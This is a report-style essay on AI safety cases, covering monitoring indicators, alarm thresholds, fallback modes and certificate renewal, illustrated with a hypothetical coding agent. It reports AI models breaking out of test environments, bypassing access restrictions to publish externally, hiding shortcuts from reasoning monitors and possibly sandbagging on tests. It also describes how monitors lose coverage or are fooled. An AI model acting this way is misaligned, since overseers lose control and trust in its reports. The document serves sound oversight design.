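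In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini recommends preparing backup claims. If the main argument is wrong, other evidence may still show that the failure rate can't be very high. For the coding agent, daily backups of customers' live systems would support the backup claim that even an unapproved change rarely does lasting damage. A backup claim limits the risk at the start, when there is no operating record.

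Testers of dangerous abilities in AI agents can't observe the catastrophe they are worried about, so they often look at the steps leading to it. They divide a task, such as an agent acquiring its own computing resources, into milestones, start the agent at each one and see whether it reaches the next. If it never does, they have an all-zero record. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such a record is worth as evidence when the agent can try many times after release.

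The number of attempts that a safety record supports depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In one example, a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. The reviewer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record supports 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The coding agent can save its work to a test branch, so it is closer to the second case.

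Both numbers assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. This could be false if the agent has a helpful user or a better tool, if it learned something from an earlier attempt, or if the model recognises tests and deliberately does worse in them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests do not check this assumption.

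## What must be monitored, and what an alarm should do

Some statements in a safety case are true when a reviewer accepts them but may be false a month later. For example, one of the coding agent's customers might add a production password to a script, a fault might turn off the misuse filter, or the people who approve merges might start approving them without checking. The developer needs to detect such changes while there is still time to act.

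The safety case is the best guide to what to monitor. For each claim and assumption that could become false, the developer picks a signal that would reveal the change and a threshold that triggers an alarm. Each alarm needs an owner, a deadline and a response agreed in advance, so that an engineer alerted at three in the morning already knows whether they may switch off the product. If nobody can think of a signal for an important assumption, the reviewer should know that before granting the certificate. The developer can then replace the assumption with a technical barrier or ask for a smaller operating region.

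### Exits, failing assumptions and harm

The developer should monitor separately for region exit, failing assumptions, and harm or near misses, because any of these can happen without the others. An engineer who gives the coding agent a production password takes it outside its region, even if the agent never uses the password. An assumption can fail while every customer stays inside the region, for instance if someone posts on a forum a phrase that gets past the misuse filter. The agent can also do harm inside the region while every assumption holds, for instance by writing a subtle security flaw that a careful reviewer misses, in which case the safety argument has a gap.

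A near miss is an event in which one safeguard fails or comes under pressure and another prevents harm. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so a developer can learn from them sooner.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how a false assumption can let a system leave its certified operating region without anyone noticing at first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta has disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's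 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

A developer therefore can't count on the model to notice that it has left its certified region. The assumption that the environment is isolated is easy to monitor without the model's help. A small program inside the environment can try to reach an outside website every few minutes and raise an alarm if it ever succeeds.

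Other exits are harder to recognise. Christensen and colleagues intend their score for recorded situations to also test, during operation, whether a system is still inside its region. If the coding agent's 5,000 users each have one session a day and the test wrongly flags 10% of legitimate sessions as exits, it would produce about 500 false alarms a day. No team could investigate that many, so this kind of monitor could at most select sessions for another monitor to examine more closely.

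The table gives some of the coding agent's monitoring duties. All of the thresholds and deadlines are invented.

| What could become false | Target | Signal and threshold | Owner and deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can't write to production | Region exit | An hourly check finds any such permission | Security engineer, 15 minutes | Revoke the agent's credentials |
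| Customers' scripts hold no production passwords | Region exit | A daily scan finds one | Customer engineer, one hour | Suspend the agent for that customer |
| A person reads each merge | Failing assumption | In a week, people approve over 5% of long merges within 30 seconds | Product manager, two working days | Block merges at the customers concerned until a reader is in place |
| The misuse filter works as well as it did in tests | Failing assumption | The filter stops fewer than 95 of 100 planted requests | Misuse team, four hours | Offer only low-risk tasks until the team repairs it |
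| The agent rarely tries to reach live systems | Near miss | Seven blocked attempts in a day | Duty engineer, one hour | Read the logs and pause the sessions involved |
| No unapproved change reaches production | Harm | One confirmed case | Head of safety, immediately | Stop all sessions and tell the reviewer |

Existing tools tend to cover only the signal. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice. They found many mechanisms for detecting changes, keeping records or enforcing rules, but few that connected a live signal to the person responsible and to the evidence an auditor would want. They also warn that a model can get worse while the usual measures of a computer system's health, such as memory use, look normal. For example, the coding agent could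 be fast, available and popular while its code was full of security flaws.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Aviation has long used such indicators, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, applies them to the safety case as a whole. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of the standard, stresses the tie to a claim. A breached indicator means that something in the safety case may be false, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas an ordinary performance measure, such as how smoothly a car brakes, shows how good the product is.

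Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a driverless car passes within a metre of a cyclist at most once in 100,000 passes. If the fleet's last 100,000 passes include five that close, the company has reason to doubt the claim and should investigate the cause, even if there has been no collision.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which the metric is counted, such as a number of hours or flights. It links indicators to a safety case's claims, assumptions and evidence, to the events that could lead to an accident, and to the barriers meant to stop them. A barrier's indicator is often the most informative, because a barrier can fail many times before an accident follows.

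### Risk that rises before any accident

Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, are mainly concerned with practical drift. Staff relax a precaution to get more work done. When nothing bad happens, the relaxed version becomes normal and they relax another. None of them is trying to undermine safety. The system appears as safe as ever, but it now runs at a higher risk than anyone approved.

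The example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway at low speed, at dusk, on a wet surface. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. If the painted centreline is hard to see, one barrier is supposed to disengage the neural network before the aircraft strays too far, and emergency braking is the last resort.

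In 32 flight tests, the barrier failed 8 times, so the engineers first estimate that it works 75% of the time. To set the indicator, they add one standard deviation, which gives about 82.5%, and round to a convenient rule of at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

After deployment, the operator lets the neural network stay engaged for longer to fit more aircraft on the runway. The barrier then fails four times in ten operations, double the permitted number. The count still uses the original definition of a failure, as Denney and Pai insist it must. If the operator redefined failure to match the relaxed rule, the indicator would show no problem while the risk rose.

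The engineers combine the new record with the old one. The barrier has now worked 30 times out of 42, or 71%. The four failures also mean the centreline was obscured at least four times, which raises the estimated chance of that happening from 5% to 6.7%. Together these changes raise the probability of running off the runway from 16 in a million to about 24 in a million, a ratio of 1.49. The official risk category is still "low", so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change.

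Then the operator also tolerates larger deviations from the centreline and applies the emergency brake later. The probability rises to about 240 in a million, 15 times the original figure and above the approved limit. The airport might still have seen nothing wrong, because at that rate there is a 79% chance that 1,000 taxi operations will pass without an aircraft leaving the runway.

Denney and Pai offer these numbers as illustrations, and they don't all fit together. Elsewhere in the paper, the example limit is one accident per million taxi operations, which the starting risk of 16 in a million would already exceed. The ratios matter more than the absolute values. The indicator is also too noisy to be useful, because ten operations are too few to tell a worse barrier from bad luck. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would fail three or more times in 47% of ten-operation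 batches, setting off the alarm when nothing had changed.

Their suggestion to track the risk ratio over time is more promising. A ratio that rises from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.35 and then 1.5 over four quarters suggests drift, though no single value is alarming.

The coding agent could drift in the same way. To save time, a customer might raise the limit on how much code the agent may submit in one merge, and then let junior staff approve routine changes. Denney and Pai distinguish relaxed precautions like these from changes in the surroundings, such as customers bringing the agent a different kind of work. The developer should monitor both. It can reverse a relaxed precaution, but new surroundings may require new evidence.

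### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the coding agent's permissions block two attempts a day to reach a live system, usually because the agent has misread a configuration file. The developer wants to know if attempts become more frequent. If they are independent of each other, the chance of exactly *k* attempts in a day follows the Poisson distribution,

P(*k*) = *e*⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!.

The chance of seven or more in a day is 0.45%, so an alarm set at seven will sound about once every 220 days when nothing has changed. If the true rate doubles to four a day, the chance of reaching seven on a given day rises to 11%, and the developer will find out after about nine days on average. If the rate triples, it will take between two and three days on average.

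A different threshold would give a very different alarm.

| Blocked attempts in a day that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubled rate | Average time to catch a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 days | 2.7 days | 1.4 days |
| 7 | 220 days | 9 days | 2.5 days |
| 10 | 59 years | 123 days | 12 days |

With a threshold of ten, a doubling has almost a 50% chance of going unnoticed for the certificate's full 90 days. A threshold of five would have the duty engineer investigating a false alarm every three weeks. That does little harm if the response is to read five log entries, which takes an hour, but much more if it is to stop the service for 5,000 users. The developer can use both thresholds, having someone read the logs at five attempts and pausing new tasks at ten.

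False alarms add up across indicators. A developer with a dozen independent indicators, each with the same false-alarm rate as the one set at seven, will get a false alarm about every 18 days. People who get too many false alarms start dismissing alarms, and the developer then loses a safeguard that the safety case may rely on.

Counting over a longer period helps detect small changes. If the developer also counts attempts weekly and sets an alarm at 22, it gets a false alarm about every eight months. It detects a 50% rise in the rate in about 16 days, compared with 30 days under the daily rule. But a weekly count is slow to reveal a sudden jump, so it makes sense to keep the daily count as well.

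The threshold also has to grow with exposure. When the agent goes from 5,000 users to 20,000, eight blocked attempts a day become normal, and an alarm set at seven would sound on about two days in three. The developer should fix the rate per session in advance and calculate the daily threshold from that. Raising the threshold each time the alarm becomes annoying would be another case of practical drift.

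The Poisson formula applies only if attempts are unrelated, and often they won't be. One customer's badly configured repository might cause 20 attempts in an hour. That is worth fixing, but it isn't evidence that the agent has changed for everyone, so the developer should count affected customers as well as attempts. For the gravest events, such as a confirmed unapproved change to production, the threshold is one, because a single such event contradicts the safety case's main claim.

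### Why silence is weak evidence

Now suppose the developer has a monitor for unapproved changes to production that catches 80% of them, and it raises no alarm in 100,000 sessions. At one session per user per day, that takes 20 days. As with imperfect audits, the developer has to discount the record, here to 80,000 sessions. By the 3/*p* rule, it can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

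3 / (0.8 × 100,000) ≈ 1 in 27,000.

A rate of 1 in 27,000 would mean about 17 unapproved changes over the 450,000 sessions of a 90-day certificate, while the coding agent's objective allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance of even one. The absence of alarms is therefore very weak evidence that the objective is met, though frequent alarms could quickly show that it is not.

The developer also has to estimate the 80% catch rate, and could do so by planting 50 harmless imitations of the event and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 40, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 66% and 90%, and the lower value weakens the bound to about 1 in 22,000. Planted events also resemble events that someone at the company has already thought of. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company estimates how much its monitors catch using tests on recorded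 incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming.

The catch rate can change even if the monitor stays the same. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had AI agents carry out a hidden second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February reports that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A developer who upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor should measure the catch rate again before relying on it.

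Some sessions never reach a monitor. METR estimated in October 2026 that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). With 75% coverage, the coding agent's 100,000 silent sessions would support a bound of 1 in 20,000, and only if the unmonitored sessions were like the rest. They might differ if, for example, they escape monitoring because they use an unusual tool. The danger may lie in that tool, and the lack of alarms in other sessions would then be no evidence about it.

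OpenAI said in August that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A developer could save most of that by checking a random tenth of sessions. But for the coding agent, the bound from 100,000 sessions would then weaken to about 1 in 2,700, and nine out of ten harmful sessions would run to the end unmonitored.

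### What monitoring found in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside look at monitoring so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't have made such an operation hard to shut down.

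METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that the monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. METR nevertheless thought that reading models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks.

Any company could withdraw from the pilot at any point without the public learning of it, and companies could redact what concerned them. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its assessment. The absence of worse findings is therefore not strong evidence that there were none to report.

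A developer can make its own monitoring signal unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting shortcuts in the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

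A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning must therefore also assume that nobody has trained the model in a way that discourages it from writing down what it is doing. The developer can check its training records for this. It can also compare the written reasoning with an independent record, such as a log of the files the agent opened. If the two start to disagree more often, the reasoning has become less informative, and the developer should lower its estimate of the monitor's catch rate.

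Monitoring also finds failures that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions on outside access and published them on a public code site. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has disclosed. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen and used the idea.

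OpenAI paused access to the model and changed how it monitored it. The earlier controls had checked each action separately, but a series of acceptable steps can have a combined result the user would never have approved. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access to the model.

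This is a good example of a response that a certificate might require, but replaying known failures mostly shows that the developer has dealt with those failures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but warned against using this sort of cycle to patch one symptom after another without finding the underlying problem. Patching symptoms and fixing the underlying problem can look the same on a chart of incidents, since both reduce the number. One way to tell them apart is to test whether the model also behaves better in situations that nobody used when designing the fix.

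### How quickly an alarm should stop the system

OpenAI now monitors its agents closer to the time they act than it did in March 2026. At that time, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), its monitor reviewed internal coding agents' sessions only after they had ended, and passed suspicious ones to people. Reviewing finished sessions can reveal a pattern of misbehaviour but can't prevent the first harmful act.

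OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a fuller account. The company uses different protections at different stages. During research, when OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model to behave well, it isolates the model and monitors all of its output. When employees start using the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's chat and its source code. Isolation then gives little protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour, on filters and on monitoring, which still covers everything the model does. Once the model is public, OpenAI also investigates users after the fact. AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse across several accounts, which a check on a single request would miss.

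In a September incident at OpenAI, stopping a training job took much longer than detecting the problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account, describes how an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet connection, sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable model until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

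OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs in *Control Room*. It says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to decide, so in a case like September's, a faster stop would save little time unless someone also decided sooner.

The coding agent handles 100,000 requests a day, so about 40 go through in 35 seconds, 1,000 in 15 minutes and more than 10,000 in two and a half hours. The developer should therefore set separate deadlines for detecting a problem, looking at it, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. The decision is usually the slowest step, and the developer can shorten it by letting the duty engineer pause the agent on suspicion. An unnecessary pause would inconvenience customers for an hour, but if the engineer had to wait for a manager's approval, a customer could lose a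 live database.

How long a developer can safely wait to respond depends on how quickly harm can follow. In the safeguards example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, risk took three months to pass its limit after a complete failure, so a month to correct the problem was enough. A leaked password can cause damage in seconds, so only an automatic block is fast enough.

### Fallback modes

The developer can give the coding agent a series of fallback modes, each with fewer permissions than the one before, so that an alarm needn't stop the whole service. The developer can pause one session, or let the agent explain code but not write any. If the problem lies with one customer, the developer can suspend the agent there, and if the source is unclear, it can stop the service. The duty engineer should choose the mildest mode that makes the safety argument true again. If the misuse filter has failed,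 for example, pausing one session is too mild, because the other 4,999 users still have no filter.

Fallback modes need their own tests. In Denney and Pai's example, switching away from the neural network was a fallback, and it failed in a quarter of the flight tests. A fallback can also shift work to people who have no time for it. If the coding agent's developer responds to hasty approvals by requiring two approvers for every merge, both may approve hastily.

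The developer also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks, since a broken monitor and one with nothing to report both raise no alarms. OpenAI designed Control Room so that model output stops if the system goes down. Similarly, the coding agent's certificate bars the agent from taking new tasks while its activity log or misuse filter is out of order. To detect a broken monitor, the developer can have it send a regular signal that it is running, and plant a known test event every day. If the test event doesn't trigger the expected alarm, the developer should treat that as an alarm too.

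Stopping whenever the monitor fails is the right default for a system whose interruption does little harm. But it makes the service less reliable, and a company whose monitor breaks every week will feel pressure to let the agent run without it. For the hospital's bed-allocation agent, which can't just stop, the fallback might be a simple fixed rule that staff can follow until the monitor works again.

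### Privacy and customers out of sight

To monitor the coding agent thoroughly, the developer would have to read its customers' source code, which is often their most valuable secret and may contain personal data. Vetted businesses may refuse to allow this. A full record of every session would also create a risk, because thieves who stole it might find the passwords that the safety case is meant to protect.

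The developer can monitor many signals without anyone reading the code. It can count blocked attempts, measure how long people take to approve merges, and record which tools the agent used. A scan for passwords can run on the customer's own computers and report only whether it found one. Automated monitors can read sessions as they happen and keep only the text of those they flag, for a limited time. The developer can't learn from any of this whether the agent's code contains subtle security flaws. To find those, it needs some customers to agree to audits of finished work. Customers who agree may be more careful than the rest, so the audits could understate problems among the others.

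The developer sees even less when the model runs on a customer's own servers. A bank that uses an open-weight model can switch off any monitor that came with it, and the model's developer won't know. The bank then has to hold the certificate and do the monitoring, and the reviewer has to deal with the bank directly. The certificate could require a weekly report of the counts for each indicator, and treat a missing report as a region exit. The bank also needs a way to hear about problems found elsewhere. If another operator discovers a phrase that defeats the model's safeguards, the developer can publish a warning but can't repair the bank's copy. The certificate should set a deadline for the bank to act on such a warning.

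A report's reliability depends on the incentive to fill it in honestly. If the bank faces a stricter review after reporting ten near misses but gets a renewal after reporting none, its staff will soon stop recording them. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication and investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also includes investigations of misalignment incidents among its guidelines. A reviewer could go further and treat a near miss as ordinary evidence if the operator reported and explained it, but as a breach of the certificate if the operator concealed it.

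## When a certificate must be renewed, narrowed or withdrawn

A re-certification trigger is a date, change or event after which the safety case needs a review before operation continues. The trigger may be the certificate's approaching expiry, a change the developer wants to make to the product, or monitoring that shows a claim has failed. In each case, someone has to decide what happens to the certificate.

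### Dates, changes and new knowledge

The coding agent's certificate ends after 90 days, whatever has happened. A fixed date forces someone to check for changes that were too slow or too small for anyone to report, such as customers gradually giving the agent harder work. It does not prompt a review when an engineer adds a password on day 12.

A change trigger applies when the developer wants to alter something that the certificate fixes, such as the model version, a tool, a permission, the group of users or a safeguard. The review can finish before any customer uses the changed product, but only if the developer controls the change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many AI products run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Developers of these products need a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees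 warning before an update.

New knowledge can undermine a safety case even if the system has not changed. Better tools might bring out an ability that the tests missed, or an incident might expose a false assumption. The agent is already running by then, so the certificate also has to specify what restrictions apply during the review.

Two examples come from the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, the company's periodic public assessment of its models. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's most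 concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Scores from such tests are no longer evidence, even if a developer keeps running them.

### Impact analysis

Impact analysis determines how much of a safety case still holds after a trigger. The developer identifies every claim and assumption that the change affects, sets aside evidence that no longer applies, and repeats the old tests or designs new ones. It then argues the claims again from the results, because a score can stay the same but no longer support the claim. Finally, the reviewer decides whether to renew, narrow or withdraw the certificate. This process is much easier if every piece of evidence is labelled with the model version, settings and date it applies to.

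Suppose the coding agent's developer asks to install a new model version and, separately, to give the agent access to production systems.

| Part of the safety case | New model version | Access to production |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can't write to production | Still true; recheck the permissions | False as soon as the change takes effect |
| A person must approve each merge | Still true; recheck the settings | True, but merges are no longer the only route to production |
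| Approvers read the code | In doubt, because people may check a better model's work less carefully | In doubt, because approvers may not know how to judge a live change |
| Hired attackers couldn't steer the agent into production | Retire the result and repeat the attacks | Retire the result, because the barrier they attacked is gone |
| The misuse filter stops 95 of 100 planted requests | Retest, because the new model may word its answers differently | Retest with requests to damage live systems |
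| The monitor catches 80% of unapproved changes | Retest on the new model | Redesign, because the monitor must now act before a change takes effect |
| 9 million requests without an unapproved change | Counts in part | Counts for almost nothing |

The argument about permissions still holds almost unchanged, because the account can't write to production whichever model is using it. The evidence about the old model's behaviour must be dropped. The clean record suggests that the old model was unlikely to stumble on a route to production, but a more capable model might find one. The reviewer should therefore treat the update like a move to a new setting and count only part of the record. A cautious decision would be to give 500 users the new version for two weeks, which is 7,000 user-days, less than 2% of what the full certificate allows.

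If the agent gets access to production, the main claim no longer holds, because changing live systems is now part of its job. The objective would also have to be rewritten, perhaps as a limit on the chance of damage that staff can't reverse within an hour. The developer would have to base its case on backups, approval of each live change, limits on how much one command can alter, and the agent's own good behaviour. Relying on the agent's good behaviour is a trustworthiness argument, which is weaker if the model can recognise tests.

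The agent's clean record is weak evidence that it would be safe with production access, because its current permissions prevent damage however it behaves. Its near misses are more informative. The permissions blocked about 180 attempts to reach live systems in 90 days. Most were mistakes, and with production access the same mistakes could go through. The reviewer has good reason to refuse the request or to offer something smaller, such as permission to read production logs. A request for anything more should be treated as an application for a new certificate.

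If the developer wants both changes, it should make them some weeks apart. Otherwise, when an alarm sounds, nobody will know which change caused it.

### How to show that an update is no worse

*A Structured Approach* includes a reusable argument that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed a controlled process and can return to the old version. It also shows that the new version isn't statistically significantly worse on safety tests and that safety performance indicators stay within preset limits.

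The comparison between versions is the weak part. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 2% of tasks and the new one in 3%. If the developer tests each version on 500 tasks, a standard significance test will miss the increase about five times in six. A developer who uses fewer tasks is therefore more likely to pass.

It would be better to make the developer show that any increase in the error rate is smaller than an agreed margin. If both versions have a true error rate of 2%, the developer needs about 2,400 tests of each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version's rate is less than one percentage point higher.

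Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to raise the error rate by one percentage point, five updates can take it from 2% to 7% without any of them failing. The developer should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version the reviewer originally certified.

### Changes approved in advance

Many changes are too small to justify all this work. A pre-authorised change is one that the reviewer approved in advance, along with the tests it must pass. American regulators already approve plans for such changes to medical devices.

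An advance approval should set out what may change and by how much, how to undo the change, and when to inform the reviewer. For example, the coding agent's reviewer might let the developer replace the misuse filter at any time, provided the new filter stops at least 95 of 100 planted requests that nobody used in building it. The developer would have to keep the old filter ready for a month in case the new one caused trouble.

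A developer can pass a fixed test by luck if they try often enough. If each inadequate filter has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The developer should therefore log every attempt, and someone else should replace the planted requests from time to time.

A new model version is poorly suited to advance approval, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways its behaviour might differ. Urgent repairs should not have to wait for a review. If someone publishes a phrase that gets past the filter, delay prolongs the danger, so the developer should be able to repair the filter at once and send the reviewer the evidence within a few days. This exception should cover only changes that strengthen a safeguard or remove permissions. Otherwise, it will become the normal way to release new features.

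### When the review is late

Reviews can overrun, so a certificate needs a rule for when they do. One option is a grace period, which lets operation continue for a limited time after the certificate expires. A 14-day grace period would extend the coding agent's operation from 90 days to 104. If the chance of an unapproved change is exactly at its limit of 1 in 1,000 over 90 days and the risk is constant, the chance over 104 days is about 1.16 in 1,000. The safety case therefore has to cover the grace period from the start. No grace period should apply if the trigger for the review is evidence that the main claim is false.

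When the grace period ends, or if there is none, the agent can continue as before, continue within narrower limits, or stop. If the default is to continue, the reviewer has to prove that the agent is unsafe, and the developer has little reason to answer questions quickly because it gains from every delay.

If the default is to stop, the developer, who has to prove that the agent is safe, will want to submit a complete case early. But a reviewer who is short of staff or afraid of blame can shut down a safe product by doing nothing. The coding agent's certificate uses this default, since the agent takes no new tasks from day 91.

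When a certificate is narrowed, the developer keeps the permissions that the existing evidence still supports and has to make a case for the rest. For the coding agent, that might mean no new customers, no database changes and half the usual number of requests. The certificate should set these limits at the start, because the two sides are unlikely to agree on them on day 91.

The default can also depend on who is late. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity who applies for renewal in time keeps the licence until the agency decides. The coding agent's reviewer could adopt part of this rule. If the developer submits a complete case by day 60 and the reviewer needs more time, the agent could run within the narrower limits for 14 days. If the developer submits it on day 85, the agent would stop on day 91.

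What happens by default during a review also affects whether companies report problems. As an invented example, suppose a near miss leads to a 30-day review during which the agent must stop. A company that reports the near miss loses 30 days of sales. If it conceals the near miss, there might be a 20% chance that the reviewer finds out and withdraws the certificate for 90 days, an expected loss of 18 days of sales, so the company does better by concealing it. If the company has to suspend only the affected customers, who bring in 5% of its sales, reporting loses it the equivalent of one and a half days, and it does better by reporting. Letting the agent continue by default reduces the loss from reporting further, but then a report may change nothing. It seems best to narrow the certificate after most reported problems and to keep a full stop for concealment and for evidence against the main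 claim.

Without a rule for when to renew, narrow or withdraw a certificate, the decision has to be made under pressure after an incident. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted that OpenAI had quarantined the research model involved in an incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR had finished reviewing Anthropic's own incidents.

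### The renewal rules now written down

No AI developer yet holds a certificate quite like the coding agent's, but some written rules contain parts of the scheme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. The AI Act itself provides for certifying some "high-risk" systems, such as certain kinds of biometric identification.

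| | Anthropic's policy | EU code of practice | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | A Risk Report every three to six months | An updated model report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system |
| Change | A separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | An update before a deliberate change that undermines the report reaches the market | A new assessment after a "substantial modification" |
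| New knowledge | An analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | An update within a reasonable time of learning that the safety justification may no longer hold | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days; restriction, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
| If the review is late | No stated consequence | Possible enforcement by the European Commission | The certificate expires |

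Anthropic's deadlines leave the company considerable discretion. The 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, so delaying the decision delays the deadline. If its safeguards differ from those it described in a Risk Report, Anthropic generally has until the next report to disclose this. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report, for instance, covered models up to 15 July.

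According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

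The EU code comes closer to a working change trigger. A company that has signed it must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The grounds can include further training, new tools, a serious incident or better testing methods. The company must finish the update before it releases a deliberate change, so the default is not to release. The code also requires an update every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. The first exception is hard to defend, because new knowledge can undermine the case for an unchanged model, and without a scheduled update the company has to notice the problem itself.

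The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were also due to apply in August 2026. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

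Even then, few systems will have a certificate that can expire, because for most of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. An authorised testing organisation can extend a certificate after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the organisation must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The coding agent probably wouldn't need a certificate, because writing business software isn't on the list.

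A modification is "substantial" under the Act if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial. This gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as they can. An outside assessor could reject a vague plan, but a provider that assesses its own system doesn't face that check.

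The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They will have to report most serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, a death within 10 and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The provider and the authorities decide whether the system keeps running in the meantime.

### When models change faster than reviews

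The main objection to this scheme is that a full review takes longer than the life of the version it covers. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on 8 May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

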